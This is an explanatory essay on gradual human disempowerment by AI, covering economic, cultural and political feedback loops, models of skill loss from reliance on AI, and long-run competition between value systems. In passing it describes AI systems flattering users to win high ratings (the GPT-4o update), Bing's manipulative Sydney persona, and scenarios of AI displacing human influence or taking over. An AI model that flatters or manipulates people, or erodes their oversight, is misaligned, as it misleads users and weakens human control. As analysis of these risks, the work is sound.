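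They also disagreed about whether AI would make matters worse. Ngo expected it to help people steer society, for example by letting governments track an automated economy in far more detail than they can track today's. Christiano accepted that people might benefit enormously, but he was concerned about their relative influence. People do nearly all the steering now, and once AI systems do some of it, society is more likely to end up somewhere people would not have chosen.

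In the end, Ngo and Christiano both thought the answer depended largely on what AI systems learn from training. A system rewarded for following people's instructions might learn to do what they intend, or whatever they would rate highly. Ngo thought the first was more natural, partly because a system early in training isn't good at fooling anyone. Christiano thought the second was at least as likely, since it fits the training data as well or better. The GPT-4o update that flattered its users looks like a small example of the second.

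If Ngo is right, better AI could prevent most of the harm that Christiano describes. It might help less in Critch's story, where being careful can make a company fall behind, even if its AI does what the owners ask.

### What economies, cultures and states need from people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further than Christiano and argue that people could lose control even if every AI did the job it was given. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they break down if they neglect people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is probably more important, but easy to miss because nobody has lived in a society where it didn't hold.

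Disempowerment has two degrees, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but have a shrinking share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A firm that replaces workers with AI cuts costs and avoids minimum wages and social security contributions. Expecting automation also discourages people from learning skills, which makes them easier to replace. As wages fall, people's purchases have less influence on what firms produce, and strikes and boycotts lose their effectiveness.

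Suppose people's spending doubles from 70 units to 140 while the whole economy grows from 100 units to 14,000. They are twice as rich, but they now direct 1% of output instead of 70%. This is relative disempowerment, which would become absolute if AI companies outbid people for land and energy, a possibility Korinek and Stiglitz raised.

Culture, as the paper uses the term, includes beliefs, habits and values as well as art. Until now, people have had to spread ideas, so although harmful ideologies could spread, those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can increasingly create and pass on ideas themselves. People have reasons to let them, because an AI companion is endlessly patient and an AI-written song costs almost nothing. Once much of social life runs through such systems, people who avoid them will be left out of much of it.

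Kulveit and colleagues give one early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations and newspapers wrote about them, so Sydney became part of later models' training data. A few lines of prompting then brought out similar behaviour in a model from Meta. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

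One proposed example of relative disempowerment in culture is Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing in some ways but who have little influence on the surrounding society. Under absolute disempowerment, an ideology hostile to people could keep spreading because its spread would no longer depend on human followers.

States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and citizens can revolt. Governments have reasons to automate these jobs, since rival states may do so first and AI officials would be quick, consistent and unlikely to form a faction. In the relative case, elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones. In the absolute case, people live under rules they can't understand, and a government that no longer depends on them can treat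 them as a nuisance.

### From profits to politics and back

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can run in both directions. The state might keep companies in check, and public opinion might do the same to the state, but companies can also shape both laws and public attitudes. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to do this with smoking.

Suppose a haulage company replaces its drivers with automated trucks. It spends part of the savings on lobbying for looser safety rules and part on advertisements that present human drivers as dangerous. As voters come to accept driverless trucks, politicians find it easier to relax the rules. The company can then automate more routes, which gives it more money for lobbying and advertising. The drivers' union has lost members and has less money to argue against the changes. AI companies may have an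 additional advantage, because firms with large investments in advanced AI own most of the biggest social media sites.

Like the loop between a recommender and its users' tastes, this kind of loop settles down instead of running away if the feedback is weak enough. Here, that means each extra dollar of profit leads to less than one more dollar of profit through politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong these links are, so we can infer the direction of the effect from their argument, but not its size.

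### When taxes come from machines

Taxes are the clearest example of how the link between people and their government could weaken. Suppose a government later collects $12 in extra tax for every $10 it spends on schools, because the pupils earn higher wages. Even a ruler who cared nothing for children would fund the schools. If machines did most of the work and the extra tax fell to $1, the government would lose $9 for every $10 it spent, and the schools would stay open only if voters or the ruler wanted them for some other reason.

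Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. These states can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and their citizens tend to participate less in politics. Redistribution would not necessarily solve the problem. A basic income would protect people's standard of living, but most people would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them.

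The comparison with oil has limits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive this kind of income. States have also sometimes helped people with little bargaining power. Britain gave up the slave trade at great expense, largely because enough people thought it was wrong. But the voters and politicians who pushed for abolition had influence of their own, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce the influence of such people too.

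The support for the argument varies from step to step:

| Step | Main support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Firms and governments replace people when AI does the job better or more cheaply | Economic theory | How soon that will be true, and for which jobs |
| States treat citizens better when they need their taxes and service | History | How much other causes contributed |
| Companies turn profits into political and cultural influence | History | How strong the effect is |
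| AI companies outbid people for land and energy | Economic theory | Whether governments would redistribute income or protect supplies |
| Harmful ideas spread without human followers | Conjecture, with Sydney as a hint | Nearly everything |
| The losses reinforce each other until nobody can reverse them | Conjecture | Whether opposing forces stop the process first |

The claim that gradual disempowerment threatens humanity's existence depends most on the last step. Without that step, the problems would be serious, but a society might still correct them.

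### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks people losing influence would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, his August 2026 critique, he objects that gradual scenarios treat technology as the driving force and people as onlookers, and that these scenarios include feedback that worsens the risks but none that limits them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters struck for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

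He also expects people to react before the technology arrives. A rumour that a bank is failing can bring it down, because customers rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval whether or not such AI is close. He calls such an upheaval a social singularity. It could involve a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

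Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, redistribution and cultural resistance as restraining forces, but argue that each can backfire or weaken. They also expect AI-run police and surveillance to make revolts harder. This only partly answers the objection that the scenario leaves out restraining forces, because a conflict could come before a state has such systems.

A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it becomes less effective as machines take over their jobs. Resistance would therefore be most effective early on, when the damage is hardest to see. In the simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages even rise for a time before they collapse. The historical examples are only partly encouraging, since Jedlička himself says the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived.

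He also objects that countries will respond to AI differently. He expects the European Union to cushion job losses better than the United States, and the Chinese government to keep tight control over how AI spreads. That makes a single worldwide outcome less likely. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that hold back would end up poorer and weaker than those whose people have the least influence. But they don't show that the gap would be large enough to force a country to change course, and being poorer doesn't always do that.

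In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy because organisations and laws change slowly, which gives institutions time to adapt. Anthropic's finding that robots are still rarely cheaper than people fits this view, at least for physical work. Slow adoption would make a sudden loss of control less likely and correction easier. But it wouldn't remove the incentives that drive gradual disempowerment, which could itself take decades. The extra time would help only if institutions used it while they still answered to people.

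### AI systems that warn and represent people

If AI systems do what their users want, they might warn those users that they are losing control. In a discussion of the production web, Christiano asked Critch why an AI chief executive loyal to its shareholders wouldn't explain the situation to the board. He also asked why, if food and oxygen were running short, such an AI wouldn't work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories.

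Critch replied that the board would already have told the AI to consult it less often, because the meetings slowed the company down. The AI might warn that it would then serve the board less well, but the board would tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down together, but none would want to do so alone. As with the phantom bookings, honest warnings alone would not solve this problem, and the companies would need an enforceable agreement.

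Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and keep up with an automated economy. Delegates could read a thousand-page bill or negotiate with millions of other delegates at once, which would help people who are badly informed or find it hard to act together. They would do less for people who have lost their leverage, just as a good lawyer can't get much for a client who has nothing the other side wants. A delegate could still make good use of a person's vote, as long as votes counted.

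Kulveit and colleagues also propose taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems may own. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule prevents, the more reason companies have to get around it. They say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Measuring human influence

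To find out whether people are losing influence, someone has to measure it. Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators:

- In the economy, they would track AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital, the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.
- In culture, they would track how much widely consumed content comes from AI, how common and how deep relationships with AI are, and how well AI systems can sway people's emotions or invent ideologies.
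- In politics, they would track the complexity of laws, the use of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and whether elections and other democratic procedures still affect what governments do.

They would also watch for links between these areas, such as AI's role in lobbying. They can't yet say what level of any indicator would be dangerous, and they list finding such thresholds as a research question.

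These indicators are proxies, so they have the weakness Christiano described. If a law required people to make all major decisions, a company could have an employee approve a thousand AI recommendations a day. The indicator would show full human control, although the employee had too little time to read them properly. Complex laws are also an unreliable sign of AI influence, because they can come from human lobbyists. A better test might be how often people overrule an AI's recommendation and whether the outcome changes when they do.

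Some data collected in 2025 and 2026 are relevant to the economic indicators. The payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied show where young people are doing worse in the job market, and a company called Robocurve tracks what AI-driven robots can do. But the argument is about who makes the decisions in a firm and how much a vote still counts, which these data don't measure.

By October 2026, the idea had reached the general news media. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* explains it with the example of a hammer manufacturer whose owner has known the workers' families for years. A competitor buys robots that make cheaper hammers, so the owner has to replace the staff or go out of business. Robocurve's founder, Jay Chooi, told CBS News that gradual disempowerment is his top concern.

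The article recommends keeping detailed records of the work that passes to AI, but Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, warns that measurement is not enough. She wants companies to build in "strategic friction", points where a person has to take part before the work continues. This would also keep people in practice, so they could step in when a system failed. But a company could probably afford such pauses only if a law or an agreement applied to its rivals too.

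## Reliance on AI and human skill: models with tipping points

Three papers from 2026 model what might happen to people's skills without the practice that Mitchell's pauses would give them. Their equations have attractors in the mathematical sense. The AI in these models has no goal and is represented only by its level of capability or its share of the work. If people end up with little skill, the cause is a feedback process in which they use AI, lose practice and, in some versions, then use AI even more.

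### Skill that falls smoothly

In *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, people hand a share u of their mental work to AI. Human skill, H, then changes at the rate

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r.

In the model, people gain skill from the work they still do, lose it in proportion to the work they hand over to AI, and gain a fixed amount, r, from education. Skill settles at (a(1 − u) + r) ÷ bu, where u is the share of work done by AI, and a and b set how fast people gain and lose skill. The paper gives no values for the constants. If, for example, a and b are 1 and r is 0.2, skill settles at 5 when AI does a fifth of the work, 1.4 when it does half, and 0.5 when it does four-fifths.

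Two more equations describe the quality of the data that AI systems learn from, Q, and the capability of those systems, M:

dQ/dt = cH − dA + r₂ and dM/dt = eQ − fS + r₃.

Skilled people improve the data, which improves the AI. A and S represent the damage from AI-generated material, and both grow with u and M. The constants r₂ and r₃ represent outside help, such as careful selection of data.

The paper's printed equations do not have the tipping point it describes, at which u passes a critical share, the good state loses its stability, and skill and data quality sink to a low level. For any fixed u above zero, the equations have exactly one resting state, and it is always stable. The paper places the critical share where resting data quality changes fastest, but this is only a steep part of a smooth curve. Passing it does no permanent harm in the model. If people cut AI's share of the work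 from four-fifths to half, their skill recovers from 0.5 to 1.4.

A real tipping point could arise if u depended on H, so that people who had lost skill handed over more work.

### Two places to settle

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, include this dependence. Skill, H, and the share of tasks that people delegate, D, both run from 0 to 1, and K is the AI's capability on the same scale:

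dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D) × [γ(K − H) + δD].

In the first equation, people learn only from tasks they do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε means that people with no skill can still learn a little. In the second, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K > H) and when others delegate.

These equations have an independent attractor, with full skill and no delegation, and a dependent one, with no skill and full delegation. The dependent attractor exists at every K, while the independent one exists only when K is below 1. As K rises, the boundary between their basins moves toward the independent state. With the paper's baseline values and K at 0.9, the boundary passes through a point with skill of about 0.96 and 6% delegation, so a fairly small lapse from the independent state would cross it.

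Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people for 200 time steps, repeating each run 50 times with random variation. People started with skill of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their tasks. The AI was unavailable in 5% of steps.

| AI capability, K | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Outages raised final skill because they forced people to practise. At K = 0.9, final skill was 0.13 with a perfectly reliable AI and 0.35 with one that failed a quarter of the time. Requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI raised final skill from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full skill. For final skill to exceed half, people had to do 40% of their tasks without AI.

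The sharp drop occurs near K = 0.85, although the equations keep their independent attractor until K = 1. Park and colleagues explain that random variation pushes people across the boundary earlier. The outcome also depends on the starting values. At K = 0.9, the AI is better than the typical simulated person from the first step, so delegation starts growing immediately. At the same K but without random variation, people who started with a skill of 0.95 and delegated 2% of their tasks would keep nearly all their skill.

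So 0.85 is a weak basis for warning about particular AI systems. Park and colleagues nevertheless estimate K by dividing AI scores on professional tests by expert scores. This method puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023, already above the threshold.

People might also use the time they save to get better at something else. In a version of the model with two skills, this raises average skill slightly, but only while the AI is good at just one of them.

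### Why going back may not restore the skill

Suppose K rises from 0.5 to 0.95, average skill falls to 0.05, and K then returns to 0.5. Before the rise, an AI at 0.5 did not threaten human skill, because people were better than it. Now it is ten times as good as they are, so they keep delegating, get no practice, and stay in the low-skill basin even though K is back at its old value.

The model exaggerates this effect. Real people would presumably stop delegating to a useless AI, but in the model, with γ and δ both at 0.5, people who delegate everything continue to do so even if K falls to zero and the AI can do nothing, because the pressure to do as others do is strong enough to keep them delegating.

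If people removed the AI altogether, skill would recover. Park and colleagues say that skill would take about 2,000 time steps to rise from zero to half its full level, and that a society might need centuries to undo a decade of delegation. But their equation, with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, gives about 92 steps. Under full delegation, skill takes about as long to fall from 1 to 0.06. Recovery would be faster if training programmes and written records survived, which the model would represent as a larger ε. The loss is therefore hard to reverse while the AI remains in use, but not permanent.

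### A good state that disappears

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, start from research on ageing. X is a person's ability to reason about new problems and Y is accumulated knowledge, both on a scale like that of IQ. Each supports the other. In one of their cases, AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge. With time in years, the equations are

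dX/dt = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

dY/dt = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161(1 − 1.5h)X.

The AI's influence, h, is R⁴ ÷ (R⁴ + 1), where R is AI capability divided by a combined human score. AI capability is K₀ + 0.22X + 0.31Y, because AI partly depends on what people can do. K₀ is the part of AI capability that doesn't depend on people, and raising it moves the system toward the threshold.

Without AI, h is 0 and the person settles at X = 87.7 and Y = 104.5. At those values, reasoning adds about 14.1 points of knowledge a year and other sources add 2.1, balancing a loss of 16.2. The table shows how the resting state changes with AI.

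| K₀ | Reasoning, X | Knowledge, Y | Cut in reasoning's contribution to knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| no AI | 87.7 | 104.5 | 0% |
| 0 | 76.8 | 83.3 | 13% |
| 11.48 | 56.7 | 44.0 | 49% |
| 11.98 | 50.9 | 32.6 | 64% |
| above 11.98 | none | none | |

AI capability falls more slowly than people's scores, so R rises and reasoning contributes even less to knowledge. Just below the threshold, raising K₀ by 0.5 lowers knowledge by 11 points. Above the threshold, there is no resting state with positive knowledge, and the scores keep falling until the model no longer describes a person.

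Bringing K₀ back to 11.48 would not necessarily help. At that value, the model also has an unstable resting state at X = 45.1 and Y = 21.2, and a person who had fallen well below it would keep declining. For recovery to be possible from any remaining level of knowledge, K₀ would have to drop below 8.84. Recovery from small disturbances also slows near the threshold, from 28 years when K₀ is 2 below it to 431 years when K₀ is 0.005 below it, so the slowing could hardly be useful as a warning sign within a human lifetime.

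The threshold depends heavily on the assumed value of 1.5. At 1, even an AI with unlimited influence could only cancel the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, and Jolakoski and colleagues find no threshold within the range of AI capability they study. A threshold appears only at about 1.23 or more, where a sufficiently influential AI would make good reasoners learn less than poor ones. That minimum could be anywhere from 0.89 to 1.87, depending on how much knowledge comes from sources other than reasoning, which the data on ageing don't settle.

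Jolakoski and colleagues chose the sizes of AI's effects rather than estimating them from data. They also describe cases where AI strengthens the links between reasoning and knowledge, so that both scores rise.

### What falling test scores can show

Park and colleagues tested their first equation on mathematics results from PISA, the international assessment of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. They used internet adoption in place of D. With three parameters shared by all countries, the equation fit the data with an R² of 0.946 and did better than separate straight lines on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

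The fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. Countries' scores differ far more from one another than they change over time, so a model that starts each country near its own first score will account for most of the variation. Pupils also took the last of these tests before ChatGPT existed. Most importantly, the fit didn't use the second equation's link between skill and delegation, which produces the tipping point. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis and say the fit doesn't establish a cause.

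Scores have since fallen further. The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows* reports that mathematics scores averaged 463 across the wealthy countries of the OECD in 2025, and that declines began before the pandemic. NDTV's *Are Teenagers Becoming Weaker Readers In Digital Age?* relays the OECD's view that no single factor explains the drop in reading, which coincided with more screen time and less reading for pleasure. Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026) attributes the decline to a lack of teachers as well as short attention spans and excessive use of AI.

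By 2025, nearly half of pupils in these countries were using chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Those who used them to write essays, summarise texts and do research scored about 20 points lower in science, according to Știrile ProTV's *Testele PISA 2025 indică cele mai slabe rezultate la citire*. But this may be because weaker pupils ask for more help. The Indian Express reports that pupils who learned with AI and had lessons in judging its answers tended to do better than frequent users without such lessons.

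### What experiments have found

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from differences between the people who use it. Jolakoski and colleagues describe one by Bastani and others with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Students given unrestricted GPT-4 improved their results in mathematics practice by about 48%, but then scored 17% below the control group in an exam without it. Students given a version with safeguards improved even more in practice and showed no significant deficit in the exam.

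Park and colleagues use the 17% gap to estimate how fast people forget. But these students were still learning the material, so they may have learned less than the others rather than lost skill they already had.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants solved 12 fraction problems with AI and then continued without it. They solved fewer of the later problems than a control group and skipped more. The researchers ran a second experiment because some people in the AI group may have used the AI to pass the screening, which was meant to exclude anyone who couldn't do basic fractions.

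*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with AI learned an unfamiliar software library less well than those without it. It also describes the main evidence that experienced people lose skill. After several hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. That comparison had no control group, so something other than AI may have caused the decline.

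Other results are more reassuring. In a randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), earlier use of AI did no harm once participants no longer had it, and some of the gains remained. The follow-up test was immediate and covered the same task, so it measured what people remembered more than what they could do next. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so the difference may partly reflect who wanted help.

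The experiments show that AI can leave people less able to work alone, and that this effect depends on the AI's design. A tutor that gives hints instead of answers leaves more of the work to the student, which means a lower D in Park and colleagues' model. However, a loss of skill after using AI is consistent with either a smooth decline or a tipping point. To tell them apart, researchers could give groups different amounts of AI help for several months, then take it away and keep testing them. If there were a tipping point, skill would be much lower in one group than in another that got only slightly less help, and some groups would not recover when their AI use returned to its earlier level.

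## Long-run competition between value systems, and whether it can be stopped

People who kept their skills and their votes could still lose influence, over centuries, to groups that grow faster. A value system is the set of goals that an actor or group uses its resources to pursue. Some goals, such as leisure, art or care for the sick, use up resources that could have gone into growth. If resources bring power, groups that pursue such goals may end up with little of either, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

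### Selection for growth

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were less well fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same area, so farmers tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves.

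He takes two scenarios for the far future from earlier writers. In "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998), the economist Robin Hanson considered groups that spread through space without coordinating. Those that use every resource to reproduce and claim more space might gradually displace those that want resources for anything else. In the other scenario, which draws on Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) and later work, minds that run as software could copy and modify themselves, so the ones that work hardest would multiply. In an extreme case Bostrom described in 2014, they stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete.

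A group that grows slightly faster can eventually overtake a much richer one. Suppose two groups earn 5% a year on their assets. The growers reinvest all their earnings, while the spenders spend a fifth of theirs on things they enjoy and so grow at 4%. If the growers start with 1% of all resources, the spenders have 99 times as much. The growers catch up after t years, when e^(0.01t) = 99, so t = ln(99) ÷ 0.01, or about 460 years.

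| Years | Growers' share of resources |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 230 | 9% |
| 460 | 50% |
| 690 | 91% |
| 920 | 99% |

The growers' share of all resources, x, follows dx/dt = 0.01x(1 − x), with t in years, so it approaches 1 from any starting point above 0. If they began with a millionth of all resources, they would hold half after about 1,400 years.

Growth of 4% a year would still make the spenders enormously rich, until both groups needed the same limited land, energy or star systems.

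Recent history doesn't look much like this. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although this probably makes them less competitive. He suggests that technology now changes too fast for competition to weed out such practices, but that it could do so if technological progress slowed.

### Carlsmith's versions of the problem

In July 2025, Carlsmith gave a talk called "Can goodness compete?" at the first of three workshops on society after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. He separated several problems that people often confuse:

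- Human workers may be unable to compete. Carlsmith thinks this is true of nearly all work in the long run, but it need not mean that human values lose. Parents who hire a guard for their children don't have to be good at guarding, and an AI could serve its owners in the same way.
- Good values may be harder to give to an AI than easily measured goals. An attendee's notes, Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, record that Carlsmith distinguished the extra cost of building and running an aligned system from the cost of the values themselves, such as a rule against lying. Better technical methods would reduce only the cost of building and running the system.
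- Competition may leave all sides worse off, as with the phantom bookings or in an arms race. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that they could agree to avoid this.
- Good values may be at a disadvantage even when nobody is wasting resources by mistake. Carlsmith considers this the hardest problem, because the side with the advantage has no reason to agree to stop.

His main example of this last problem is a value system whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He calls groups with such values locusts, although he came to regret the word because it makes them sound like pests. Suppose a group could reach the next galaxy 1% faster by burning everything in this one. A group that wanted to build something here, even paperclips, would sign a treaty against doing so, but locusts would refuse because they want to burn resources.

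Carlsmith admits that he chose this rival to suit his argument, and nothing guarantees that locusts will ever exist. But he sees a pressure toward them, because most groups value growth as a means to something else, and those that begin to value it for its own sake may gain a slight advantage.

He is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would need science, spaceships and great intelligence. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness, though perhaps not much joy or kindness. He still wants limits on competition, because he finds it plausible that unlimited competition would end very badly.

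### Saving now and spending later

In the worked example, the spenders fall behind because they spend every year. They could instead reinvest everything, as the growers do, and spend it on what they value once the competition is over. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman in 2012 and Christiano in 2013. It rests on what Christiano later called the strategy-stealing assumption, that a group can copy whatever its rivals do to gain resources and differ only in how it finally uses those resources.

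If the assumption holds, each value system roughly keeps the share it starts with. Copying late also works fairly well. Spenders who took 200 years to notice the problem would still have 93% of all resources, and would keep that share from then on.

The assumption can fail in several ways. A group that objects to lying, cruelty or tyranny can't copy a strategy that requires them without giving up part of what it was competing for. A group that cares about living people has to feed and protect them while it competes, because those people can't wait a thousand years. Groups that stop to think carefully may also lose to reckless ones.

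A group that cares what its descendants or its AI systems will want is also at a disadvantage, because it has to check them, while a group that is happy with any powerful successor does not. If checking slowed growth by only a tenth of a percentage point a year, and the two groups started at equal size, the group that didn't check would be 99 times as large as the other after about 4,600 years.

Even a group that could copy its rivals would have to be willing to consume less now for benefits in the far future, which Assadi considers uncertain.

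### When defence is cheap

A patient group also needs a time when it can safely start spending. If it starts while a rival is still growing, the rival will pull ahead, which matters a great deal if the rival can then take what the group has. The next table shows how much of its resources the patient group would have to spend on defence if the rival put everything it owned into attack.

| Defence needed per $1 of attack | Against a rival of equal size | Against a rival ten times as large |
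|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 1% | 10% |
| $0.10 | 10% | 100% |
| $0.50 | 50% | more than it has |
| $1.00 | 100% | more than it has |

Cheap defence doesn't permanently protect the group from a rival that keeps growing. If the group must spend one cent to counter each dollar its rival spends on attack, it can't hold out against a rival more than 100 times its size. The patient strategy works best if defence is cheap and all the resources within reach already have owners, so that nobody can grow much further.

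Assadi draws a historical parallel with the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distance might protect groups in space in the same way. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe should make it impossible to travel beyond a few dozen of the nearest galaxies.

Before then, it is much less clear that defence would have the advantage. An attacker has to send its forces a very long way, but the most efficient structures in space may be large and easy to hit. A weapon might also start a chain reaction that destroys everything around it, however well defended. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that war in space would favour the defender.

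### Competition that produces cooperation

The argument so far assumes that competition has a single winner. The AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned this in a keynote at the second workshop, in San Diego in December 2025. Plankton compete fiercely for resources in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no species has displaced all the others. Growing stronger brings diminishing returns, limited energy forces each species to specialise, and every new species creates opportunities for others.

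His main mechanism is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's advantage depends on how common it is. As one species spreads, others gain more by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks.

Reversing a sign in the earlier purchasing example, where the advantage of switching was x − 0.4, shows the effect. Suppose that the growers' advantage is 0.4 − x, because other groups unite against them as they become powerful. Their share then changes at the rate

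dx/dt = x(1 − x)(0.4 − x).

At x = 0.2 the share rises by 0.032 per unit of time, and at x = 0.7 it falls by 0.063. The attractor is now at 0.4, so growers and spenders coexist.

Millidge argues that human values came from competition. Groups whose members help one another tend to defeat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. Many other animals have similar drives. He thinks competing AI systems might develop values we would recognise for the same reasons, and perhaps something like liberalism, which lets people with different aims work together.

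For this to happen, he says, the AI systems would need roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, good communication and a memory of past dealings (which may be why the vending-machine agents' emails became more honest over their simulated year). Cheating must also be possible, because many human values exist to prevent it. Finally, the systems must be unable to work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them, so that they rely on general rules such as "don't steal".

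AI systems might communicate and remember much better than people do, and they might be able to read one another's thoughts. But some could become far more powerful than the rest, or calculate so well that they have no use for general rules. Millidge also thinks many cooperating minds might merge into one, because AIs could avoid the problems of loyalty that have limited the size of empires. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer new land had to worry that the general would want the throne, but an AI could send a copy of itself. If the minds did merge, Millidge doubts that the world would ever leave that state.

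Commenters on the talk object that AI systems could trust and help one another without including people. Companies keep agreements and value their reputations, but a world of only companies would contain nothing that most people care about. Humans cooperate mainly with others of similar power, and they often treat other animals badly.

Millidge's own conditions support this objection. If cooperation requires roughly equal power, people will have trouble meeting that condition once AI can do everything they can, unless they still have something to bargain with. Commenters also note that strategic partners, unlike real friends, leave when the partnership no longer benefits them.

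Millidge says he has no good answers about what people should do, but he suggests making as many AI systems as possible share human values, so that they can unite against the few that don't. He also suggests connecting human brains to computers so that people can take part.

### What could end the competition

According to Assadi, any of three things might prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent actors, or a strong advantage for defence.

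A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Countries might create one by agreement, or a single country might conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. If the country's output grew by the same factor relative to the rest of the world's, its share would reach about 76%, which might still be enough to conquer the rest.

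Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, took turns at the best spots, and enforced the rules themselves. Rival states might one day jointly build machines to enforce their treaties, but each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them. In 2015, entrants in a programming contest were asked to hide a cheat in software for checking nuclear disarmament. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon.

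This kind of agreement deals well with arms races. To stop locusts, the other groups would have to prevent anyone from creating them, and enforce the ban against people who never agreed to it.

If competition always produces an evolutionary future when all three safeguards are missing, the chance of such a future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

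If each probability is 50%, the result is 12.5%, and if each is 20%, it is 0.8%. To dismiss the possibility, someone must therefore be fairly confident at every step or almost certain at one. The figure is a minimum because a world government could exist and still fail to act, though Assadi would reduce it by the chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first. The figure also doesn't cover whether the resulting world would be bad.

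A world government that stopped this competition could be worse than the competition itself. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who warned that a worldwide totalitarian state might be unusually stable. Its leaders would see no better way of life abroad, and they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. A good world government, on the other hand, might not last. Even a million years of it would cover at most 0.1% of the one to two billion years that complex life on Earth may have left.

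### How an institution could last for millions of years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Lock-in means that some feature of society stays fixed for a very long time. Past governments have fallen because of foreign enemies, the deaths of leaders, new technologies and rebellions. The paper describes how an institution that relied on AI could avoid each of these.

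The institution would first have to preserve its values. A written constitution doesn't cover questions its authors never considered, but a stored AI mind that had learned their views in detail could answer them. Copies protect the stored information against damage. Suppose each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1% chance of being wrong after a year, and every year the institution restores all the copies to the majority value.

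| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong in a given year | Average wait for an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | 3,400 years |
| 5 | 0.001% | 100,000 years |
| 11 | 0.00000004% | 2.3 billion years |

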